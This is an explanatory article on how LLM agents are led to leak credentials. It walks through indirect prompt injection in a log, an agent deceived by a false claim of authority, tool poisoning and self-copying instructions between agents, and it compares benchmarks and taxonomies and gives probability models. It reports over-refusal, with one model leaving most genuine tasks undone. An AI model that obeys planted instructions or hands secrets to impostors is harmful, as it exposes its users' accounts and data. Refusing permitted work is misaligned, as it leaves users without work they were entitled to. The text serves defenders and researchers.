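# Prompt injection, social engineering and inter-agent propagation as ways to extract credentials from LLM agents

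## Agents, credentials and the three ways to get at them

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools such as file reading, web browsing, email or code execution. People use agents to repair software, sort mail and pay bills. Much of that work requires a login, so the agent often holds credentials or can fetch them. A credential is a string that grants access to whoever holds it, such as a password, an API key (which one program presents to another to use its services) or a session token (which keeps a user logged in).

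Attackers have three main ways to get an agent to give up a credential. In prompt injection, the attacker supplies text that acts as an instruction to the model. In social engineering, the attacker deceives the agent about identity, authority, urgency or purpose so that disclosure looks like a proper part of the task. In inter-agent propagation, one agent passes a secret, a malicious instruction or a false claim of authority to another.

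### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, follows. The software around the model assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then produces either a final answer or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the software runs it, appends the result to the prompt and sends the prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model produces a final answer. Anthropic describes the loop in its own agent, Claude Code, in much the same terms.

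The context is all the text the model reads before producing its next output, and it grows as the agent loops. According to GitHub's *The agent loop*, GitHub's coding agent sends the model the whole conversation on every call, including all earlier tool results. A password that enters the context at the third step is therefore still there at the fortieth. When the context nears its size limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, which may or may not include the password.

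The loop also combines text from very different sources. Codex labels each item with a role that indicates how much weight it should get, but the model still reads the user's request and a stranger's web page in one pass. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that such labels try to separate "instruction" from "data" in a technology that does not inherently distinguish them.

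Suppose an online shop's order service starts to fail after an update, and an engineer asks an assistant to fix it. The assistant reads the service's log, finds failed connections to the database, and opens the settings file to check the database's address. The file also holds the database password. The fault is a mistyped address, so the repair doesn't require the password, but the password is now in the assistant's context. *PRISM* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) starts from almost the same case, a debugging assistant that reads a production settings file and picks up a key it doesn't need.

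### Where credentials sit

Passwords are often kept in settings files and in environment variables, the named values that an operating system passes to a program when it starts. An agent running on a developer's own machine can usually read both. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and code for agents. It describes skills as having ambient authority, meaning that an installed skill inherits all the privileges of the program that runs it, and nobody approves its use of each credential.

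Agents also have their own settings files. Many agents connect to outside tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and some MCP setup guides recommend writing keys directly into the configuration. GitGuardian, a company that sells secret-detection software, searched public code on GitHub for these keys and other secrets. Its *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* counts 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117 still worked. In another GitGuardian summary, 14% of the leaked secrets are connection strings for one common type of database, which can contain the kind of password in the order-service example.

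Users paste keys into the chat as well. According to *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026), a pasted key can then end up in conversation history, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages. Memory outlasts the task, so if the assistant saves notes on the repair with the password in them, a later, unrelated job can bring the password back into the context.

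Some credentials aren't in any file the agent would come across. A password vault stores secrets centrally and releases them to approved programs. In stricter designs, the vault attaches the secret to an outgoing request, so the model never reads it. Cloud providers run a metadata service from which software on a rented machine can request temporary credentials, as Amazon's AWS documentation describes. Unless someone has blocked access to the service, a command that an agent runs on the machine can request them too.

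Credentials can also reach the model without the agent opening anything. Programmers often print values to the screen while debugging, and agent software commonly captures printed output and feeds it to the model. Chen and colleagues attribute 1,007 of the 1,371 issues they found in carelessly written skills to such output.

### Three routes out for one password

The order service logs the requests it receives, and anyone on the internet can send it one. An attacker sends a request containing instructions for any AI system that later reads the log to send the service's settings to an outside address. The assistant opens the log because it needs to in order to find the fault. The attacker's instructions are now in its context alongside the engineer's request, and if the model follows them, it sends out the password. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the overriding text is in material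 the agent reads. In direct prompt injection, the person typing to the agent supplies that text.

In another case, the log is clean, but the assistant receives a message from someone who claims to work on the database team. The sender says that the outage is losing the company orders and that the team needs the current password to check whether it has expired. The request resembles what colleagues do for one another, since GitGuardian finds that staff copy secrets into messages and tickets during urgent troubleshooting. It also doesn't tell the assistant to drop its instructions. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi et al., 2026), which tests agents with fake login pages, defines its attacker as one who presents disclosure as a step in an ordinary workflow, so the agent has to work out whether the recipient is entitled to the secret.

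The password can also leak without an attacker. Say the company has a second agent that writes incident reports. The two agents use a shared context, a running record that several agents write to and later agents read. The assistant quotes the settings file there to show the mistyped address, and the reporting agent copies the passage, including the password, into a report that goes to forty people and an outside contractor. Tapwal and colleagues describe secrets spreading this way into summaries, code, logs and final answers. An attacker can use the same path. If the assistant repeats the log's planted instruction in a note, the reporting agent receives it from another of the company's agents and may be unable to tell that an outsider wrote it.

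Researchers divide these routes into finer categories. Many also grade attacks by pressure level, or how hard the attack pushes the agent, but they define the grades differently.

### Exit channels

An exit channel is the path by which a secret leaves. The password in the example has at least these:

- a reply, if the assistant quotes the settings file in its answer;
- a tool argument, if it hands the file's contents to an outside tool that checks configurations;
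- a web request, if it sends the password to an outside server;
- a form, if it types the password into a page that imitates the database's login;
- a log, if a test script prints the password and a logging service stores the line;
- a message to another agent, such as the entry in the shared context.

Tool arguments are easy to overlook because agents routinely pass text to tools. *ContextLeak* (2026) describes a malicious tool whose name and description induce an agent to select the tool and pass its own context as the input. Messages between agents are hard to see because users normally look only at the final answer. *Judging Before Propagation* (2026) points to an earlier benchmark, AgentLeak, that also audits those internal messages and shared memory.

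The definition of a leak depends on which channels a study monitors. Tapwal and colleagues define one as a secret that appears in the last agent's final output. Ahmed and colleagues count values that the agent submits to an unauthorised destination, while Chen and colleagues monitor network traffic, files written to undeclared places and printed output. A password that reached the shared context but went no further would count as a leak under some definitions but not others, so leak rates from different studies can rarely be compared directly.

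### Why credentials differ from other private data

An attacker can use a working key immediately, whereas someone who obtains a customer's home address still has to find a way to exploit it. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), an internet standard for one common type of token, states that "any party in possession" of the token can use it without further proof of identity. The database password is slightly less useful to an attacker, who also needs a network connection to the database. Temporary cloud credentials expire, but a long-lived API key may have neither limit.

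A credential works until someone revokes it, which can take a long time. *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) searched about ten million websites and found 1,748 valid keys that had been publicly visible for an average of twelve months. After the researchers wrote to the owners, the number of keys still visible fell by half within two weeks, from 1,405 to 706, but the number that still worked fell by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. Many owners had evidently deleted the key from the page without revoking it, even though cached and archived copies of the page can remain. Deleting the password from the incident report would likewise not help much, because somebody has to change it in the database and in every program that uses it.

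The damage a leaked credential can do is also hard to guess from the string itself. Demir and colleagues found that 119 GitHub tokens gave access to 9,720 code repositories, 3,496 of them through a single token. A large bank's exposed key gave access to the service where the bank stored other secrets, so one leak could have led to many more.

### Misuse without disclosure

Now suppose the company moves the database password into a vault that attaches it to each database request, so the model never reads the password and cannot repeat it. The attacker changes the sentences in the log to request a copy of the customer table instead. The assistant sends the query, the vault authenticates it, and the database returns the table, so the attacker gets the customers' data without any credential leaking.

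The problem is much older than language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing file because the compiler had permission to write there.

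A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that is tricked into using it for someone who lacks it. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own special permission, and no way to keep them apart. An agent is more vulnerable because it takes in free text from anyone who can get a line into a log, whereas the compiler took only a file name from its user. The NCSC therefore calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy".

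Kenney and colleagues, who build a vault product, concede the same about their own design. On their 25-point risk scale, the vault lowers the risk of a pasted secret from 25 to 4, but lowers the risk of a connection with too many privileges only from 20 to 15. These scores are the team's own judgements, not measurements, though the difference between the two reductions is what one would expect from Hardy's story.

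### How a test is scored

Researchers plant fake secrets and check where they turn up. Chen and colleagues gave each skill mock credentials in the format of real ones, with a unique marker in each to trace any leak to a particular skill and run. Ahmed and colleagues compare the values an agent submitted with the planted ones, and ignore the agent's own account of what it did. Using fake secrets puts no real accounts at risk and makes the scoring exact. However, an exact comparison can miss a secret that leaves in altered form, and a model may handle an obviously fake password differently from a real one. Companies also plant fake secrets, called honeytokens, in live systems. As *PHANTOM* (2026) explains, nobody has a legitimate reason to touch a honeytoken, so any use of one is a clear alarm.

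The leak rate is the share of test runs in which at least one protected value reaches a place it should not. A run that leaks one password counts the same as a run that leaks a dozen. The attack success rate is the share of attack runs that reach the attacker's goal. A run can count toward one rate but not the other. If the order-service password ends up in the incident report but never reaches the attacker, the run counts only as a leak. The copied customer table is an attack success even though no protected value leaked.

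Neither figure registers an agent that protects secrets by doing nothing. For that, a test needs legitimate tasks among the attacks and a count of false refusals, legitimate tasks left undone because the agent treated them as unsafe. Ahmed and colleagues pair every fake login page with a genuine one. (Their false-refusal rate includes every genuine task without a submitted form, whatever the reason, so it is somewhat broader than the name.) They also report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of attacks without a leak and the share of genuine tasks the agent acted on. In one setting the agent sorts an inbox containing a single fake or genuine account message among unrelated mail:

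| Agent | Leak rate | False-refusal rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.8% | 88.3% | 54.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.8% | 63.8% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 14.1% | 43.8% | 71.1% |
| An agent that never acts (by arithmetic) | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Opus 4.8 looks excellent in the inbox by leak rate alone, but its balanced accuracy is barely better than that of an agent that never acts. This measure is perhaps too harsh here, because nobody had asked the agent to log in anywhere, and ignoring an unexpected account message is often sensible. But when the user did ask for a login, the same model left only 6.6% of genuine tasks undone and leaked credentials in 31.2% of the attacks, which suggests that much of its safety in the inbox came from not acting. Balanced accuracy also gives the same weight to an unpaid bill as to a stolen password, which few companies would do.

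The leak rate under attack should also be compared with the rate when nobody attacks. Chen and colleagues ran each suspect skill three times in normal use and three times with hostile text in the material it read. In the order-service example, the password reached forty people and a contractor without any attacker, and someone who tested only the version with the poisoned log would have attributed the leak to the log.

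## How the attacks are classified and what pressure means

Suppose an attacker obtains the order-service password. The company needs to find out what the attacker controlled, why the assistant acted on the attacker's text, and how the password got out. It has to answer each question separately, because the same planted sentence can sit in a log or an email, and the assistant can send the password in a web request or type it into a form. A label such as "indirect prompt injection" describes only where the text was.

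### Three axes

An attacker may control the user's prompt, the content the agent reads, a tool or skill, or another agent. An attacker who can only add lines to the order service's log still has to get the assistant to send the password somewhere, while one who controls the tool that checks configurations can wait for the assistant to hand over the settings file. MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps public catalogues of attack techniques, covers control of a tool in *AI Agent Tool Poisoning*, including altered tool descriptions, hidden code and redirected output. These kinds of control overlap because an agent reads what its tools return. According to MITRE's *Poisoned AI Agent Tool*, a poisoned tool may deliver a prompt injection.

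The attacker's text can work as a command, a deception or an ordinary-looking request. A command tells the model to do something other than its task, and a deception misstates who is asking or what they are entitled to. An ordinary-looking request may do neither, and only ask for something people routinely ask for at work. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) gives an example based on EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. A user asks Copilot to summarise an email thread, and a hidden message in the thread, starting with "please", asks for a reply containing the full conversation and the earlier attachments.

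Few classification schemes separate the wording of an attack from its delivery. One that does is from the security company CrowdStrike, which gives each prompt injection one code for the delivery channel and another for the style of manipulation. A blunt command and a polite request in the order-service log would have the same delivery code but different style codes.

The remaining axis is the exit channel. MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* describes data leaving in the inputs to a tool that can write, such as one that sends emails, edits documents or updates customer records. Blocking an assistant from contacting unknown websites doesn't stop data from leaving through a customer record. A block on the right channel works whether the attacker used a command or a lie, so this axis is useful to a defender who can't tell which it was.

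Four positions, three ways of working and the six exit channels of the order-service example make 72 combinations, only some of which have names in the published schemes.

### What the published schemes sort by

OWASP, a non-profit known for ranking software security risks, has two lists that are relevant to credentials. OWASP (2026) covers applications built on language models in general, and OWASP (2025) covers agents. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the top three risks on the general list are, in order, prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. Excessive agency, which means giving a system more power to act than is safe, was sixth in the previous edition.

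OWASP's ranking is a poor guide to how often each attack happens. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners put prompt injection first for the third year in a row, although its headline describes incidents as limited. This time, OWASP compared the practitioners' views with thousands of real incidents. Michael Bargury, a member of the project's expert review board, says the practitioners' views and the incident data agreed most clearly on excessive agency.

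*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) is closer to the subject, but its ten entries mix causes with consequences. Some describe what an attacker has corrupted, such as the agent's memory, its supply chain of outside tools, or the messages between agents. Others describe what goes wrong afterwards, such as Agent Goal Hijack, Tool Misuse or Cascading Failures. The poisoned log could therefore count as both a goal hijack, because the planted line redirects the assistant, and tool misuse, because the assistant sends the password through a tool it is allowed to use.

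Credentials come up most directly under Identity and Privilege Abuse. In Sotiropoulos's example, a coding assistant holds a powerful GitHub token, which leaks to a less privileged agent during a task handoff, without any attacker involved. An attacker then asks the second agent to make a private repository public, which it can do because it now has the token.

The entry Human-Agent Trust Exploitation covers deception of people, such as when an agent tells a finance worker that a fraudulent payment has passed its checks and the worker approves it. No entry specifically covers deception of the agent. The message falsely attributed to the database team would probably go under Agent Goal Hijack, with the poisoned log, although it misrepresents who is asking and doesn't change the assistant's instructions.

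MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) catalogues attacks on AI systems by stage. Its 16 tactics, which include Credential Access and Exfiltration, are the attacker's aims at each stage, and its techniques are the means of achieving them. One attack therefore gets a series of labels. The technique *LLM Prompt Injection* covers how the attacker gets in, and its subtypes correspond to the axis of control. *Direct* prompts come from a user of the model, *Indirect* prompts arrive through a separate channel such as a website or database, and *Triggered* prompts are set off by an action or event in the victim's environment. The poisoned log is both Indirect and Triggered, since the planted line arrives in a file and does nothing until the assistant opens it.

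The next label depends on where the password was. Unsecured Credentials covers passwords in plain files and environment variables, while MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting* covers those an agent can fetch through its connections to document stores, code repositories, email or chat. The last label describes how the password left the system. Using several labels is more informative than using a single category, and it shows a defender several places to interrupt the attack.

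ATLAS is weaker on how an attack's text works on its target. Its Impersonation technique describes an attacker who poses as an executive, colleague or supplier to trick a target, which closely matches the database-team message. But MITRE assigns that technique only to ordinary enterprise systems, while it assigns LLM Data Leakage to generative and agentic AI. ATLAS also catalogues what adversaries do, so it has no natural place for the password that the reporting agent accidentally copied to forty people.

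The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a broader taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which also covers attacks on systems that classify or predict. Its 2025 edition sorts attacks on generative models by the attacker's objective and by the capabilities the attack requires, such as control over material the model will read. Like MITRE, NIST separates direct attacks from indirect ones. Its objectives are too general to show how data left the system, since a stolen password is a compromise of privacy whether it was sent by email or in a form.

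The academic survey *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025) uses yet another classification, sorting more than thirty techniques into four domains. It places prompt injection under input manipulation, attacks between agents under protocol vulnerabilities, and social engineering under system and privacy attacks, alongside techniques for working out what data a model was trained on. The domains mostly follow the part of the system under attack, so two messages with nearly the same wording can fall into different domains.

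*LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) sorts threats by source. Endogenous threats come from flaws in the agent. Exogenous threats, such as indirect prompt injection, come from an outside adversary and run in one direction. Interaction threats come from the back-and-forth between an agent and its surroundings, and include social engineering and the spread of malicious information between agents.

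The table applies four of the schemes to the order service. The placements follow the wording of each scheme's categories, and some fit only loosely.

| Route | OWASP, agentic list | MITRE, ATLAS | Ferrag and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction in the log | Agent Goal Hijack | Indirect prompt injection | Input manipulation | Exogenous |
| False message from the database team | Agent Goal Hijack, for want of a closer entry | Impersonation, though not listed for agents | System and privacy attacks | Interaction |
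| Planted instruction that the assistant repeats in the shared context | Memory and Context Poisoning, or Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Prompt self-replication, if the attacker designed it to be repeated | Protocol vulnerabilities | Interaction |

The schemes are most consistent in how they classify the poisoned log. A count of "social engineering attacks on agents" would vary greatly depending on which scheme was used.

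### Where injection and social engineering overlap

Suppose the planted line in the log contains a false claim that the engineer has already approved sending the settings to an outside auditor, followed by an instruction to the assistant to go ahead. The line is prompt injection because it contains an outsider's instruction, and it is also social engineering because it lies about permission. Boots (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, uses almost the same case, in which a report from another agent falsely claims the user's approval and instructs the recipient to proceed. The paper concludes that such a report can fit both descriptions.

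The size of the overlap depends on how broadly one defines injection. MITRE defines prompt injections as malicious prompts that make a model act in unintended ways, and says they "often" aim to make it ignore its original instructions, so a message that overrides no instructions can still count. Infosecurity Magazine's definition is even broader and includes cases where a legitimate user's input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer didn't intend. Under that definition, nearly every successful deception of an agent is a prompt injection, and the term is not much help in choosing a defence.

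The difference matters for defence. Xu and colleagues trace indirect injection mainly to what they call instruction boundary collapse, the failure to keep directives separate from data. They trace social engineering mainly to a different weakness, which they also link to other failures among cooperating agents. If they are right, an assistant that perfectly separated instructions from data could still give the password to an attacker posing as the database team, because it would correctly treat the attacker's message as information without detecting that the information was false.

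In the mixed case, a tester can try the line once without the claim of approval and once without the order to send the settings. If the assistant leaks only when the claim is present, the obvious fix is to check the engineer's actual permissions. If the order alone is enough, the assistant is following instructions in text that it should only read.

### Attempt, success and cause

Boots defines synthetic social engineering as a deliberate attempt to mislead an AI agent, through messages, evidence or interactions, that exploits its responses to social cues and aims to make it act against its authorised objectives. "Synthetic" refers to the recipient, so the sender can be a person, a script or another agent. The database-team message therefore qualifies even if a human typed it.

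An attempt needs an adversarial purpose, a misleading representation that matters to the task, and a cue, such as authority or obligation, meant to influence the agent. The statements don't all have to be false. For example, the sender may really work on the database team but falsely present that job title as conferring a right to the password. Boots therefore separates the question of who is communicating from the questions of what evidence supports the claims and whether the user has permitted the action, since proof of the sender's identity answers only the first.

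If the colleague honestly believed that the team was entitled to the password, there was no attempt. If an investigator cannot establish the purpose, Boots records the case as indeterminate. The password is just as exposed whatever the purpose, which is a good reason not to use counts of attempts as counts of leaks.

An attempt still counts as an attempt if the agent refuses, so success is recorded separately. Boots also gives separate scores to the agent's judgement, the action it requests and the action that takes place. The assistant might believe the sender's story and try to send the password, but an outside check might block the message. The password would not leak, but the company would still learn that its assistant would have sent it without the check. A study that counted only completed actions would wrongly attribute the block to the model.

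Cause is the hardest of the three to establish. If an assistant sends a password after a message claims authority, the claim may not be the reason, because the assistant might have sent it to anybody. In one of Boots's tests, the recipient requested an unapproved action in all 60 runs with a claim of authority and in all 60 without it, so the attack always succeeded and the claim had no visible effect. To find a cause, a tester has to run matched versions that differ only in the cue, and the attack must fail often enough without the cue that adding it could raise the success rate.

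### Five meanings of pressure

Some researchers explicitly grade the pressure in their attacks. One benchmark, for example, has thirteen attack categories and three pressure levels. Others vary something similar under another name, as Boots does with appeals to authority and to earlier agreements. At least five things can count as pressure. Here is each at a low and a high setting in the order-service example.

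| What varies | Low setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|
| How openly the attacker requests the secret | A message asks for a copy of the settings file | The message asks for the database password by name |
| Urgency or authority in the wording | The sender mentions no rank and no deadline | The sender claims to run the database team and says that orders are failing by the minute |
| What the attacker knows, and whether the agent can check | The sender knows only that the shop has a database, and the assistant can look the sender up in the staff directory | The sender names the engineer and the failed update, and the directory is offline |
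| Persistence over turns | One message with no follow-up | The sender writes again after each refusal and builds on whatever the assistant has conceded |
| Number of tries and adaptation | One line in the log, written without any feedback | Hundreds of separate requests to the order service, each reworded in the light of the last result |

Openness is the only dimension where it isn't clear which end is the harder test. Asking for the password by name applies more pressure in the everyday sense, but it also makes the target obvious. A model that refuses to reveal passwords may still hand over a file that contains one, so a researcher could reasonably label either version "high".

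Urgency and authority are the easiest kinds of pressure to isolate, since a tester can add a sentence without changing the facts. In Boots's authority comparison, one agent asks another to mark a venue's capacity as verified. In one version, the sender adds a clause saying that, as "verification coordinator", it certifies the figure. The evidence, the requested action and the user's permissions are the same in both versions.

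The row on knowledge combines inside knowledge, which makes a false story more plausible, with a missing directory, which removes the means of testing it. The two tend to go together in real attacks but call for different judgements of the agent. Skipping an available check is careless, but an agent that has no way to check can still decline or ask the engineer. Boots varied the availability of evidence separately from the claim of authority. Where the required record was missing, the correct response was to leave the value blank and mark it uncertain. The user's actual permissions remained visible throughout, so the recipient could always check whether an action was approved.

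One comparison in Boots measures the effect of appealing to an earlier agreement. In both versions, the recipient agrees to a limited task and later receives a request that goes beyond it. The agreement, the later request and the number of turns are the same, but only one version cites the agreement as a reason to comply. The comparison could be mistaken for a test of persistence because the exchange takes several turns, but testing whether persistence wears the agent down would require varying the number of turns.

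Repeated tries differ from persistence because each one can start afresh. An assistant that has refused the same sender four times may have all four refusals in its context, whereas one that opens a new log tomorrow may have no record of today's refusals. Adaptation differs from both because the sender responds to the recipient. Boots compared a sender that could do this with one whose messages were fixed in advance, and gave both two chances to follow up, so the number of approaches was equal.

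The victim's own records can also undercount attempts. MITRE's Prompt Crafting technique covers revising a prompt until it works consistently. If the attacker does this on a private copy of the same agent, the company's log shows only one attempt, which appears to be the lowest setting in the table.

### Why levels from different studies do not fit one scale

The five have no common unit, so nobody can say whether one blunt demand for the password is more pressure than a hundred polite requests for the settings file. If level three means an urgent demand in one study and ten follow-up messages in another, the shared number does not show which attack was harder to resist.

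Levels of the same kind aren't much better. They give an order, which the researchers usually chose before testing, but the step from one to two need not equal the step from two to three. The order can even be wrong for a particular model. An agent trained to be wary of urgent messages might leak less at the "high" setting than at the "low" one. That would be a finding about the model, but it could easily be mistaken for noise in the scale.

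Many natural ways of building a harder attack change several things at once. A tester who adds a deadline, the engineer's name and a follow-up message has raised three rows of the table. Such an attack may be realistic, and a company may care only that it works. But if leaks go up, the result doesn't show which change was responsible, and it can't be compared directly with a study that raised only the urgency.

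The effect of pressure also depends on how often the agent complies without it. In Boots's authority test, the agent already complied in every run, so added pressure could not increase the rate. The same pressure might have a large effect on a more cautious agent. The user's task can matter too. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 leaked far more often when the user had asked for a login, and a pressure scale that ignored the task would not capture that difference.

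Ferrag and colleagues list success rates from eight studies in one column, though the figures aren't directly comparable. They include at least 50% for adaptive indirect prompt injection, 93% for an attack on phone agents through their surroundings, and 100% for a composite backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted in the model. The backdoor attacker first needed a way to tamper with the model, while the injection figure is for attacks that got past existing defences. The online shop couldn't use either number to decide which attack to worry about, since that depends mostly on what an outsider can reach.

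Comparisons within one study are more reliable if the model, task, exit channels and scoring stay fixed and only one kind of pressure changes. The results may still not apply to other agents. Boots's experiments all use one small model, Qwen3-4B, in two fictional briefing tasks, and the same sentence could affect a larger model repairing an order service quite differently.

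## Formal models: why secrets escape and how small risks add up

The engineer's request and the attacker's line in the log reach the model as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and nothing in the architecture enforces which part to treat as instructions. Training makes the model more likely to follow the engineer, but it may still sometimes follow the log. Even if a single attempt is unlikely to succeed, the probability that at least one succeeds can become large over many attempts or many agents.

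### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

SQL is a language for querying databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types SQL into something like a search box, a careless program pastes it into a query, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the query and the visitor's text separately, so that the database treats the text as a value to look up, whatever it contains.

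In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of the NCSC argues that language models have no equivalent of the parameterised queries that stop SQL injection. Carrying out instructions and storing data are different operations in a database engine, but a model only predicts the next token. David C thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever stop prompt injection as completely as those queries stop SQL injection.

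Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn this kind of argument into a theorem. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The word "send" gets the same embedding whether the engineer or the attacker wrote it, so the embedding alone can't show who did. They then give the lowest error rate that any method could achieve in telling trusted from untrusted text by the model's internal representations, if both kinds are equally common:

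error = ½ × (1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the two kinds of representation. It is 0 if they are distributed identically and 1 if they never overlap. The best method is wrong half the time when TV is 0 and 1% of the time when it is 0.98. TV must be 1 for the method to make no errors.

The overlap is certain for single embeddings, but a model's later layers combine each token with the text around it, including any labels that mark the source. Pant and colleagues assume that the representations still overlap in those layers, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The assumption is plausible because attacks keep working, but that means most of the support for the conclusion comes from the attacks rather than the formal argument.

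Their security property requires only that the model's decisions about tools stay the same when someone re-encodes untrusted text without changing its meaning, so an assistant that obeyed the planted line in every encoding would satisfy it. The theorem also doesn't apply where a separate program outside the model decides which tool calls go ahead.

*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) derives a limit for filters that rewrite prompts before the model reads them. It applies to filters that leave every safe prompt unchanged and rewrite similar prompts in similar ways. When a series of safe prompts gets closer and closer to a prompt on the line between safe and unsafe, such a filter has to leave that prompt unchanged too. Text doesn't vary continuously, so the proof uses continuous extensions of the data. The result doesn't apply to filters that can reject a prompt outright, though these may refuse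 some safe prompts.

### How models infer who is speaking

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured whether models rely on role tags, the labels that agent software attaches to text. They put the same passages of web text inside five different role tags and trained simple classifiers to recognise the role from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags.

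They then applied the classifiers to text whose style did not match its tag. In four mid-sized models, the classifiers still labelled text as the user's when it read like a user's message but carried a tool-output tag. The average probability they gave to user text was between 76% and 88%, and the probability of tool output never exceeded 20%. The models seem to identify a speaker mostly by writing style, which an attacker can imitate.

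This confusion also predicted whether attacks worked. The team wrote 212 framings for one instruction to upload a file of secrets, and hid them in web pages that an agent had to summarise. Over 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% where the instruction registered least as user text to 70% where it registered most. The relationship held after they controlled for the role that each framing claimed, although some other feature of the wording could still have affected both the confusion and the success rate. Even for the same instruction, the probability that an injection works varies with the framing.

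### Many tries at one agent

Suppose that each line an attacker plants in the log has probability p of getting the password out, and that the tries are independent. One try fails with probability 1 − p, so n tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1%, the probability that 100 tries all fail is (0.99)^100, or about 0.37, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance of success passes 50% at the 69th try. Anyone on the internet can send the order service a request, so making 100 tries takes very little effort.

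To keep the risk from 100 tries below 5%, the company would need p to be about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Confirming a rate that low takes many test runs. By the same formula, an assistant that leaks in 1% of attacks would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 300 test attacks without a leak.

Real tries are rarely independent. Suppose that half of all assistants are immune to the attacker's wording and the other half leak 2% of the time. The average is still 1%, but 100 tries at one randomly chosen assistant have only a 43% chance of succeeding at least once. Whenever such hidden differences persist from one try to the next, using the average p in the formula overestimates the chance of a leak. In the extreme case, an assistant always responds to a given line in the same way, so repeating the line does not increase the chance of a leak.

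An adaptive attacker has the opposite effect, because p rises as the attacker drops the wordings that fail. Each try then needs its own probability, and the chance of at least one success is one minus the product of the failure probabilities. The company can also reduce n. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, so failed tool calls may reveal them early. If the company cuts an attacker off after ten tries at 1% each, the chance of success is just under 10%.

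### Many agents reading one secret

The same formula applies when several agents read one secret. Say the assistant has quoted the database password in the shared context, where three other agents read it. If each has a 20% chance of copying the password into its own output, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (0.8)^3, or about 49%.

Tapwal and colleagues use this formula for what they call propagation amplification. They acknowledge that it treats the agents as independent, but describe the assumption as conservative because once one agent copies the secret into the shared context, later agents become more likely to repeat it. In their view, this strengthens the conclusion that risk grows with the number of agents.

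Re-exposure doesn't affect the quantity that the formula describes. The exact chance of at least one copy is

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)(1 − q₃)

where q₁ is the first agent's chance of copying the password, q₂ is the second agent's chance if the first did not copy it, and q₃ is the third agent's chance if neither of the others did. This holds with or without independence. Every term describes an agent that has seen no earlier copy, so whatever happens after the first copy drops out. Re-exposure raises the number of copies and leaves the chance of a first one unchanged.

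Suppose that each agent has a 20% chance of copying the password if nobody has copied it yet, and a 60% chance if somebody has.

| | Earlier copies have no effect | An earlier copy raises the chance to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one agent copies the password | 48.8% | 48.8% |
| Average number of copies | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Chance that the last agent copies it | 20.0% | 34.4% |

The last row matters because Tapwal and colleagues count leaks only in the last agent's output, while their formula also includes copies by any other downstream agent. Re-exposure does raise the risk under their definition, but the formula doesn't calculate that risk.

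Assuming independence can also overstate the risk. A tester who measured each agent's overall copying rate in the re-exposure case would find 20%, 28% and 34.4%. Treating these rates as independent gives a 62% chance of at least one copy, when the true figure is still 49%. Tapwal and colleagues' lower bound still holds, as long as its minimum probability applies to agents that have seen no earlier copy.

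They also report that the leak rate rose as they lengthened their pipeline from one agent to four, but they don't give the rate at each length. The four agents run different models and do different jobs, so adding agents changed more than the pipeline's length.

All of this assumes that one failure is enough. If a secret or an instruction has to pass through every agent in a line, the probabilities multiply and extra agents help the defender. Three agents that each pass it on 20% of the time let it through only 0.8% of the time. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) describes this for agents that see only part of the earlier conversation, where a single agent that doesn't pass on the attack breaks the chain.

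### Instructions that copy themselves

An attacker can write an instruction that tells each agent to pass it on. The standard model for the early stage is a branching process, in which each infected agent infects a random number of others. The average is

R = contacts × probability of infection per contact

If an agent passes text to five others and each has a 30% chance of adopting the instruction, R is 1.5. One infected agent then leads to an average of 1.5 new infections in the first round, 2.25 in the second and about 58 in the tenth. If the chance is 10%, R is 0.5 and the average number of new infections falls each round. The expected total, including the first agent, is then 1/(1 − R), which is 2.

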